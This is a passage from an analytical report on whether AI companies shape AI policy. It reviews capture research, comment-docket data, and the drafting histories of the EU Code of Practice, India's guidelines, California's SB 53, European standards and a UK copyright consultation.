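The commission had made these proposals by the spring of 2020, before the ruling on open meetings. Some of its most successful advice therefore came from the period when the public could not attend its meetings. This was partly because Congress was writing the defence bill that spring and summer.

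The resemblance is better evidence of influence than NAIAC's list of adopted recommendations, because Congress had created the commission to produce such proposals and was waiting for them. The commission's final report included draft legislative text that congressional staff could copy. But others wanted some of the same things, including Stanford and other universities, which had been campaigning for a national research cloud, so the task force might have been created without the commission.

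EPIC's suit was about access, and the rulings did not examine how the working groups reached their proposals. The opinions contain nothing like the April 2025 emails in which an official told the climate scientists what their group was meant to do. The commission probably affected policy more than the Climate Working Group did, but its court record contains much less about who framed its questions.

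## Interviews and comment files on industry influence over AI policy

Few lawsuits have opened the files of AI advisory bodies, so recent studies of whether companies steer AI policy have mostly relied on expert interviews, news stories and the comments that agencies receive. All of them are about capture, in which an industry repeatedly and knowingly turns policy away from the public interest. Capture is hard to prove, even when there is reason to suspect it.

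### What would prove capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss criticize observers for treating capture as proven when it is only plausible. They discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, told a railroad president that the Interstate Commerce Commission could be of great use to the railroads. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator.

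Carpenter went further in his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013). Most researchers, he argued, had shown only that an agency's decisions correlated with what the industry wanted. Taken together, his writings on the subject ask for three things:

1. *A departure from the public interest.* People disagree about what that interest is, so Carpenter suggested in the online magazine ProMarket that researchers compare policy with the purposes of laws that Congress has passed.
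2. *An industry that caused the departure.* Carpenter and Moss's definition, which Philip Wallach quotes in a review of their book, requires the "intent and action of the industry itself". Carpenter also wants researchers to name the mechanism.
3. *No better explanation.* An agency may side with companies because it is representing them as it represents others, because it has good reasons to give some firms more weight, or because the public's interest and the industry's happen to coincide.

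When an agency drops a planned testing requirement for AI models after developers object, the developers may have captured the agency. They may also have been right that the test didn't work, or the law may have required the agency to limit the burden on small firms. To tell which, a researcher would have to find out why the officials changed their minds.

Carpenter's standard is hard to meet, as *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, points out. It may be too strict for AI, since much American AI policy consists of voluntary commitments and executive orders, often with no detailed statute to compare them with. A study that falls short of the standard therefore gives no reason to think that policy is free of capture.

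### What experts meant by agenda setting

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. Thirteen were with congressional staff, academics, researchers and American civil society organisations, and four were with people at think tanks in the EU and the UK. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

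Interviewees described agenda setting as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. In ten interviews they cited academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who then influence officials. In nine they cited information management, in which companies withhold information or release it selectively.

Wei and colleagues use the term for much more than the choice of a body's questions and options. Their definition takes in any effort by companies to stress particular perspectives, set priorities in policy conversations or frame problems in their own favour. The interviewees' examples included:

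- arguing that regulation would cost the United States an AI arms race with China;
- holding workshops for policymakers on which risks from AI matter most;
- publishing voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for regulation;
- promoting convenient measures of harm, such as the demographic diversity of the people in generated images;
- moving a debate into technical detail, where companies know more than officials and other groups find it hard to take part.

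Most of the influence described in these interviews and comment files is persuasion by outsiders. None of the published examples describes a company, or anyone else, writing a committee's questions, though a few come close. A think-tank executive working on EU policy said that the stage before a law is drafted is potentially the most important, because the framing is settled then, and that powerful companies could be more involved in it than others. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, though this concerns who was heard rather than who wrote the questions.

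Interviewees also described companies paying for technical staff inside government. A former congressional staffer said that extra expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because companies are buying influence, or because better-informed offices drop bad ideas. Carpenter's third requirement is meant for cases like this.

The interview method weakens the figure of 15 out of 17. The interviewer showed people a table of mechanisms, invited them to add others, and asked which were most relevant. The Pew survey of voters found that people mention an issue much more often when it is on a list than when they are given no list. Agenda setting was in the table and broadly defined, so it covered more examples than a narrower category would have. The count shows that experts who follow AI policy widely recognise agenda setting, but not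 how often it works.

The interviews also fall well short of Carpenter's standard, and Wei and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they had no agreed benchmark for the public interest. Most did not think American policy had been captured, though many worried about how much influence industry had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, which is the classic theory of capture.

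### A hundred news stories

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery and "hyping technologies". The team built the list from earlier research and weekly discussions among seven experts over more than ten months. Two team members then separately read each of 100 news articles and marked the mechanisms they saw, along with the passages that supported each label.

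The two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. They discussed the disagreements and dropped any label they couldn't agree on, which left 249 instances. This is a reasonable way to settle a difficult coding task, but a different pair of readers might have reached a rather different total.

The articles came from two places:

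| | Shared by researchers | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture mechanisms | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a revolving door between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

Researchers picked the first group of articles from their own reading because the stories were about regulation and capture. The Reuters stories came from the months around three AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying can't be both common and almost absent in the same industry, so most of the gap must come from how the articles were chosen.

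A news sample is especially bad at detecting a steering group's influence, because reporters need an event. They will cover a fine or a minister's speech, but not an official asking a trade association to suggest consultation questions, unless somebody leaks the email. The way Birhane and colleagues selected Reuters stories probably also affected which mechanisms they found. They kept only stories whose headlines contained certain words, including "antitrust" and the names of several large companies, which would favour stories about companies in legal trouble. In the resulting sample, "elusion of law", meaning that companies ignore or misread existing laws, was one of the two most common categories.

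Breaking a copyright law isn't capture in Carpenter's sense unless the company also got officials not to enforce it. Likewise, a company can exaggerate what its product does without changing any policy. The 249 instances are therefore reported conduct, some of which might lead to capture.

Perhaps the most relevant label for consultations is "government adopting industry framing", which appeared alongside arguments about competitiveness in eight articles. A reader can see that a minister and a company are using the same argument, but not whether the company persuaded the minister, who may already have wanted economic growth.

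Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Yet they call on policymakers to treat it as an emergency, a much stronger conclusion than these articles can support. The list of mechanisms is still useful for knowing what to look for.

### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets about AI, which are the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with supplementary attachments and near-identical campaign letters. A language model then extracted the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

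Their statistical model estimates that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources, while one from a university or civil society organisation cites more than nine. The table gives citation rates at equal length, with businesses set at 1:

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
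| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The differences between businesses and trade associations on research, and between businesses and universities on government and legal sources, could be due to chance.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical material they submit. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone produce it in AI policy. Comparing comments at equal length removes the effect of volume, which was Wagner's concern, but industry did not dominate the totals for research cited either. Businesses cited 748 research works and trade associations 443, compared with 1,302 for civil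 society organisations and 1,146 for universities.

Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cite law at more than three times the companies' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms rely on informal sources and leave the legal argument to their associations. Comparing only individual firms with universities therefore understates how much evidence industry provides.

Self-citation is also less of an industry habit than one might expect. Universities and businesses were both among the 38 organisations that made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which haven't been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

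However, a citation count doesn't measure knowledge, since a company's most valuable information may be unpublished internal test results, which it cannot cite. Tran and colleagues also did not examine how commenters used their sources, and they could not measure the effect on regulators because many of the dockets haven't yet led to a rule. They included only dockets that received some government response, so a consultation that an agency abandoned without responding would not be in the data.

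### Whether the studies conflict

The interviews suggest that industry has powerful influence, while the comment files show that businesses offered less evidence than almost everyone else. These findings are compatible because they concern different channels. Information overload, which includes flooding an agency with comments, came up in only one of the 17 interviews. The experts worried much more about private meetings and the stories companies tell about AI. Tran and colleagues themselves note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

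The low citation count is consistent with the interviewees' complaint about information management, since a company that keeps its best information to itself would cite few sources in its comment. But a company with little to add would also cite few, so it is impossible to tell from the comments alone which explanation is right.

Advocacy came up in 13 of 17 interviews, while only 3% of Reuters articles contained lobbying. Experts who work on policy see routine meetings that Reuters has no reason to report, which may explain the gap. In early 2024, no interviewee thought that companies were seeking capture by changing governance structures, a category that includes weak federal policy overriding state law. Interviewees might give a different answer now, since President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at stopping states from regulating AI. The order alone doesn't show what companies did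 to get it.

These findings are consistent with the idea that influence depends more on who writes the questions than on who answers them. But none of the researchers measured the question-writers' influence, so the findings would look much the same if the question-writers had none. Tran and colleagues recognise that dockets ask different questions, and their model adjusts for differences between dockets to compare commenters fairly. Those differences are the main interest for someone studying steering groups. Birhane and colleagues mention industry's part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but only as background.

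A direct test would need the early drafts of an agency's questions, a record of whom officials met while writing them, and the final version. If a question about liability disappeared after a meeting with developers, researchers would at least have a mechanism to investigate. They would still have to meet Carpenter's other requirements, since the officials may have dropped the question because another agency was already working on liability.

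### Why officials still need industry

None of these studies treats the presence of companies as capture in itself. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical expertise. One interviewee described a congressional hearing at which former senior officials who now worked for a cryptocurrency exchange mixed helpful information with points that suited their employer.

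*Regulatory capture and quality* uses a formal model to explain why a government might tolerate industry influence. An industry can spend money on influence that only shifts the regulator's preferences, or on producing information that shifts them but also reduces uncertainty about a policy's effects. The prospect of influence can lead the industry to produce more information, so making the regulator immune to influence is not generally best. The reasoning resembles Gilligan and Krehbiel's defence of specialised committees and has the same limits.

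By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the outcome. Other commenters can correct for this when the facts are public, and the comment files suggest that universities and civil society organisations supply plenty of published evidence. They can do much less when only a developer has the facts. Interviewees complained that companies disclosed little about their training data and that OpenAI had released less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

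## Drafting groups in AI governance compared through their texts

Some AI drafting groups publish successive versions of their work, so anyone can compare them and see which words a few people added, softened or removed. Unlike an interview, the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's memory. But it doesn't show why the drafters changed a sentence or which options they rejected before they published anything.

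### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Lawmakers left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply.

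The AI Office, part of the European Commission, chose thirteen independent experts to write the Code, five as chairs and eight as vice-chairs. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office wanted people with expertise and no financial interest in the outcome, and a mix of genders and countries. The thirteen led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the online opening session on 30 September 2024, including AI companies, campaign groups, rightsholders and academics.

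Of the five control points, the Act largely settled the remit, and the AI Office decided who could take part. The thirteen experts controlled most of the rest. They wrote the drafts, the accompanying questions and the explanations of how they had used the replies. They also questioned participants at the working group meetings through European Commission "interactive polls".

The chairs worked fast. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second draft 336. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024 and the second draft came out on 19 December, so the chairs had three weeks to work through 354 submissions, or about 17 a day including weekends. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they warned that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". They published a third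 draft on 11 March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, more than two months late.

Two commitments moved in opposite directions between the second draft and the final text:

| Version | Independent testing before release | Checks on datasets from other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Reasonable checks before signing a contract for data |
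| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for some risks, under conditions the company assesses | Seek assurances about copyright, check that they are plausible, and sample the data if they fall short |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Harder for companies to exempt themselves | Try to find out whether the collector obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required, with two exemptions | No such measure |

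### Independent testing before release

In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs proposed that companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The AI Office or outside evaluators could do the testing. In open questions beside the text, the chairs asked when independent assessment was appropriate and when it seemed "counterproductive or unnecessary," which invited respondents to propose exceptions.

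The second draft let a company go without outside assessors for a particular risk if it had the expertise to do the assessment itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of comparable models already on the EU market. The company made both judgments itself. If it needed an assessor but could not find a qualified one after a good-faith search, it could assess the model internally and explain why.

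The chairs explained the change in a box below the text, which makes this one of the better-documented edits in any AI consultation. Companies had objected that there were few qualified assessors and that the rule could in effect require approval before release. Other participants had wanted stricter testing than the first draft required. The chairs wrote that they had tried to clarify when outside assessment was needed, and that companies could still disagree with the assessors' recommendations. They kept the commitment on testing after release, to which few respondents had objected, and added detail, such as legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

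The chairs reversed part of this in the third draft. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the draft as a whole much weaker than the first but welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Industry bodies called the same provisions "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Some in industry asked the chairs to encourage outside assessment without requiring it.

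The final *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the requirement for independent evaluation. An encyclopedia entry on the Code lists two exemptions. A company can skip the evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The second draft had allowed a looser comparison, with models already on the market.

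Company pressure doesn't easily explain this sequence, since the companies objected throughout and the requirement became stricter after December. The Act probably allowed a weaker commitment too, because its preamble mentions testing by either internal or independent external testers, "as appropriate". The remaining explanations are criticism from other participants, advice from the AI Office, and the chairs' own judgement. Several of the thirteen had published research on outside evaluation of AI models, and a different thirteen might well have settled for the December wording. The drafts don't show how much each factor mattered, because the chairs did not report how many submissions took each side or what the AI Office advised.

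### Datasets that somebody else collected

EU copyright law allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access to mine them for data, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Many developers collect web pages with their own crawlers, but they also train on datasets that other organisations compiled. If those organisations ignored the opt-outs, the developer in effect ignores them too.

The first draft required companies to make reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract for a dataset, and the chairs encouraged them to ask how the supplier had handled opt-outs. The commitment became much more demanding in December. For private datasets, companies would seek assurances about the data's copyright status, and that the supplier had lawful access and had stayed within the legal exceptions. They would then judge whether those assurances were plausible. Without sufficient assurances,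 especially for public datasets, they would examine random samples rather than every work.

In March, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) dropped the sampling and the questions about copyright status and lawful access. It asked companies only to make reasonable efforts to learn whether the data came from crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to avoid. Looking at the supplier's website could be enough. The final Code dropped the check on other organisations' datasets. It has five copyright measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), one fewer than the third draft.

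Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the law professors who led the copyright work, introduced the third draft as one that "retains core elements of the first two drafts in a simplified and clearer form". That is a fair description of much of the chapter, but the introduction did not mention that they had narrowed this measure, which was a substantive check, and they gave no reason for doing so. The chairs who worked on safety, by contrast, had explained many of their December changes in boxes.

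The last change is even harder to follow because the chairs published no draft between March and July, so participants could never comment on a text without any dataset measure. The EPA similarly updated its modelling after the comment period on the endangerment finding.

Lobbying by AI companies is an obvious explanation, since sampling large datasets would have been expensive and could have produced evidence for lawsuits. But COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public's right to use creative works, also thought some copyright measures in the second draft were too broad, including one on lawful access. The chairs may also have concluded that a duty to have a copyright policy doesn't extend to checking how other organisations behaved. And once the measure had become a question about robots.txt, it may have seemed too minor to keep.

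COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025) criticised the third draft for narrowing the scope of companies' copyright policies. Users' and rightsholders' groups often disagree, but both were dissatisfied with this March draft. In *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, the Swedish rightsholders' group Rättighetsalliansen was most worried about pirate sites. In December the chairs had asked companies to avoid "widely known" pirate sites, but in March they limited this to sites that courts or public authorities in Europe had recognised as such. The new test is clearer, but it leaves out pirate sites that no court or authority has recognised.

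### Other changes between the drafts

Several smaller edits show the range of what happened to the text.

- *Measurable targets.* In December the chairs attached possible performance indicators to many commitments, for example that outside assessors should get access to a released model within 30 days of asking. They removed all the indicators in March. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments and that nobody should expect indicators in the final version.
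- *One safety report.* Under the first draft, the safety report that a company sent to the AI Office had to be the same one it used for its own decisions. Respondents argued that company lawyers would then insist on approving research into risks before staff could do it. The chairs dropped the rule in December and gave that reason.
- *Outside permission.* The first draft asked companies to set out when a release would "require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. In the final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask companies to describe whether and how "input" from such actors influences the decision. The word "authorisation" has gone.
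- *Discrimination.* Large-scale discrimination was on the list of risks that every company had to treat as systemic in the first draft. The list shrank to four in March: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies still have to look for other systemic risks, and the final text has a structured process for doing so.
- *Regular reviews.* Companies had to review their safety frameworks yearly in the first draft and every six months in the second. The final text went back to a year, or sooner if something important changes.

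Apart from the reviews, these changes reduced what companies had to do. A reader who saw only this list would conclude that industry had won, while one who followed only independent testing would conclude the opposite. Counting all the changes would not settle the question, because someone would still have to weigh a lost indicator against a new testing requirement. The starting point also matters, because drafters who expect to make concessions may begin with more than they hope to keep.

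Some of the changes have a legal explanation. In December the chairs wrote that the AI Office's guidelines might be a better place for parts of the systemic risk list, because the Act's definition must mean the same thing whether or not a company signs the Code. At the end of the process, the safety chairs cited "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

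In every draft, the chairs assumed that the rules on systemic risk would apply to only a few companies, which they put at about 5 to 15 in their final statement. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it. The burden the Code imposes therefore depends on a threshold the chairs had no power to change, and comparing the drafts can't reveal this because the assumption stayed the same throughout.

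### Separate access and conflicted consultants

Companies that provide general-purpose AI models had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round, in addition to the sessions open to everybody. The first was on 23 October 2024, about three weeks before the first draft, and the chairs listed it among the sources for that draft. The Commission justified the workshops on the grounds that these companies were the main addressees of the Code, and promised to send minutes to all participants. As of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), it was still only planning extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models.

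In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, published an investigation concluding that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*). The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. That denial is hard to reconcile with its own description of the workshops, though the Commission may have meant that everyone had a fair chance to be heard.

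In June the two groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, about the consultants helping the AI Office. The Commission had hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Wavestone had said in 2023 that it would help Microsoft bring its Copilot assistant to French companies, and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The tender had barred organisations with conflicting interests that might harm the work. The groups said the Commission had not responded to their earlier criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

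These appear to be conflicts of interest, and the Ombudsman had warned the Commission about a similar contract in 2020. But the groups complained about eligibility for the contract. Showing that the consultants affected the Code would require a passage that changed after they advised on it. The published drafts name the thirteen experts but not the people who sorted the submissions for them.

It is unclear how the Ombudsman resolved the complaint. She opened an inquiry into the Code after another complaint, from a member of the European Parliament. The member thought the Code exempted companies, in some circumstances, from the Act's requirement to keep information on how much energy their models use. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman asked it to explain why it could not assess individual parts, and requested a meeting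 by 20 March 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

If the Commission was right about its powers, it was in the same position as the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, with one text to accept or reject. Rejecting the Code was unattractive because the chairs delivered it on 10 July and the rules it explained took effect on 2 August. The Commission could have written common rules itself under the Act, but not in three weeks. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was adequate. The comparison is imperfect, since the AI Office had given the chairs legal advice all along and could have raised its objections early.

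Technology companies complained that the drafts were too restrictive, while publishers and other rightsholders thought they conflicted with copyright law. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which belonged to three of the four working groups, said the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the final text, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

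Complaints from both sides are weak evidence that drafters found the right balance, although drafters sometimes take them as a sign of it. Each side has a reason to complain about nearly any text while the next draft is still open. Meta's refusal to sign is somewhat more informative because it came after drafting ended. It suggests that at least one large company did not get what it wanted, but the four companies that signed may have got more of what they wanted.

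### The "red lines" of the EU's expert group

The Commission had used a much larger group for its first attempt at AI principles. In 2018 it appointed 52 people to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia. The group, whose tasks included writing ethics guidelines, published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and released the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019.

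Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, described the drafting in *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), an article in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had the task of drawing up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By Metzinger's account, Ala-Pietilä first asked him to take out the phrase "non-negotiable", and then industry representatives and other members who wanted a positive vision insisted on removing the term "red lines" altogether. The published text instead has a section on "critical concerns".

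Both published versions contain "critical concerns" and no list of prohibitions, which confirms part of this. But the December draft already used the softer heading, so the most important edit happened before publication, and a comparison of only the December and April texts would show a modest revision. Metzinger's article is the main source for the earlier wording, and he was on the losing side of the argument. The other members may have thought, reasonably, that bans did not belong in voluntary guidelines.

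Losing the argument in the guidelines did not kill the idea. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations in which it did call for a ban on large-scale scoring of individuals. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, dealt with the old concerns in three different ways:

| Concern | Ethics guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Critical concern | Prohibited for public and private bodies in defined circumstances |
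| AI systems that pass as human | Critical concern | Companies must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Critical concern | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |

The expert group deserves little credit for the ban on scoring. Many politicians and campaigners opposed scoring by then, partly in reaction to reports about China's social credit system, and the European Parliament pressed for a wider set of prohibitions than the Commission first proposed. The sequence of events suggests that the softer wording in 2019 had little lasting effect where political demand for a ban was strong. On weapons, the limits of EU law probably mattered more than anything the group wrote.

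### India's two committees

India's IT ministry set up a subcommittee on AI governance in November 2023, under an advisory group led by the government's principal scientific adviser. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the subcommittee, which was to find gaps in the existing rules and recommend a framework for trustworthy and accountable AI. The ministry published the subcommittee's report for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it formed a drafting committee, again under Ravindran, to review the feedback and finalize the guidelines. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* came out on 5 November 2025.

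The basic approach survived the consultation. Neither text proposed a general AI law. Both relied on existing statutes and voluntary commitments from industry, and both included a national database of AI incidents and a body to coordinate the ministries. Other things did change:

- *Principles.* The January report had eight, with headings familiar from international AI guidelines, such as transparency, accountability, and fairness and non-discrimination. The November text has seven "sutras", including "Trust is the Foundation" and "Innovation over Restraint". Under the latter, responsible innovation takes priority over caution when other things are equal.
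- *Institutions.* The subcommittee recommended a coordinating committee of ministries with a technical secretariat. The drafting committee proposed an AI Governance Group with an expert committee to advise it, and gave a role to India's AI Safety Institute.
- *Scope.* The November text has much more on promoting AI, including access to computing power and data, and training.

The drafting committee adapted the seven sutras, including "Innovation over Restraint", from a report on AI in finance that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had published in August 2025. "Innovation over Restraint" therefore has a more specific origin than a concession to companies that had responded to the consultation, though it looks like one. The two small committees shared several members, including Ravindran and the lawyer Rahul Matthan.

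Respondents could still have influenced the result, for instance by convincing the drafters that the January principles were too vague. To check this, researchers would need a breakdown of what the 2,500 submissions asked for, which the government does not appear to have published. The inclusion of the Safety Institute has a simpler explanation. The government announced the institute at the end of January 2025, after the subcommittee's report had come out, so the drafters were incorporating a decision that others had made. The greater emphasis on promotion also fits the government's IndiaAI programme, which was already paying for computing power.

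Judging by the two texts, new members and borrowed principles explain the most visible change better than the submissions do. But the comparison shows less about the effect of membership because Ravindran was chair throughout and the ministry stayed the same. The main approach may have persisted because of him, because of officials, or because of a lack of strong objections.

### California's report and its law

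In California, the texts to compare are a report and a statute. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and asked for expert advice on workable rules. The working group was led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments for three weeks, and issued *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. They wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular legislation.

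State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, in July and presented the changes as a response to the report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law closely matches the report in several places. The report favoured more transparency, and the law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The report recommended a system for reporting incidents, and developers must now tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both support protecting whistleblowers. The report warned against relying on computing power alone to decide which companies to cover, and the law combines a computing threshold with a revenue threshold for its heaviest duties.

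The report and SB 53 match less closely on outside evaluation. The report describes a need for third-party assessment of developers' safety claims. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any.

These similarities are weaker evidence of the report's influence once SB 1047 is included in the comparison. That bill already required published safety protocols and incident reporting and protected whistleblowers, and the legislature passed it before the working group existed, so the report can't have been the source of these ideas. The report may still have made them easier for Newsom to accept, because they now came from experts he had chosen, one of whom had opposed SB 1047. His veto is the most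 likely reason that SB 53 lacked the earlier bill's stricter provisions, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut down a model.

The cases also share personnel. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report and a vice-chair for the EU's Code, and Anka Reuel contributed to both. When two governments arrive at similar provisions, such as published safety frameworks, their agreement is weaker evidence that the provisions are sensible if some of the same people wrote both texts, though companies had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily.

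### European standards, where the drafts are harder to see

For AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, the AI Act leaves many details to technical standards. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write them. They gave the work to a joint committee with five working groups.

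The committee doesn't publish its membership, so campaigners searched for members online. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 people who claimed to take part. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%, while 13 (9%) came from civil society organisations. People who advertise their membership on LinkedIn may not be typical of the committee, and Corporate Europe Observatory is a critic of industry influence. However, the Commission accepted that industry has the majority and defended this as useful for technical work.

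Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for years, told the campaigners that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies with an internal policy can submit it, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame". Other participants described employees of one company attending as members of several national delegations and supporting each other's comments.

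The big working groups had not produced the standards on time, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to give the six most delayed ones to small drafting groups of experts already active in the committee. They also allowed a standard to skip the usual second vote and go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, when national bodies collect comments on a complete draft. A small group of experienced people will probably finish sooner, but outsiders normally first see a European standard at the enquiry stage, so they can't compare that draft with earlier versions. Removing the second vote gives the small groups' text more weight and leaves the other members with one fewer chance to reject it.

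## Response data from the UK and Canadian AI consultations

The UK and Canadian governments have released enough response data to compare what officials asked, what people answered and what ministers then decided. Published drafts show how a text changed, but rarely how many people asked for each change. The UK offered four options on copyright and AI and said which one it preferred, but most respondents chose a different one. Canada asked 26 open questions about its national AI strategy and used language models to sort the answers.

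### Four options for copyright

Companies train AI models on billions of texts, images and recordings, many of them copyrighted. In the UK they generally need permission to copy these works, and the exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. On 17 December 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the culture department and the Intellectual Property Office opened a ten-week consultation on changing the law. Officials wrote the options without an advisory subcommittee, so they acted as the steering group.

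The UK government gave the reform three objectives: control for rightsholders, access to content for developers, and transparency about what developers use. It preferred option 3, which resembles EU law.

| Option | What it would do | Online replies | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
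| 2 | Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest of the four |
| 3 | Allow data mining unless the rightsholder opts out, with transparency measures | 3% | 3% |

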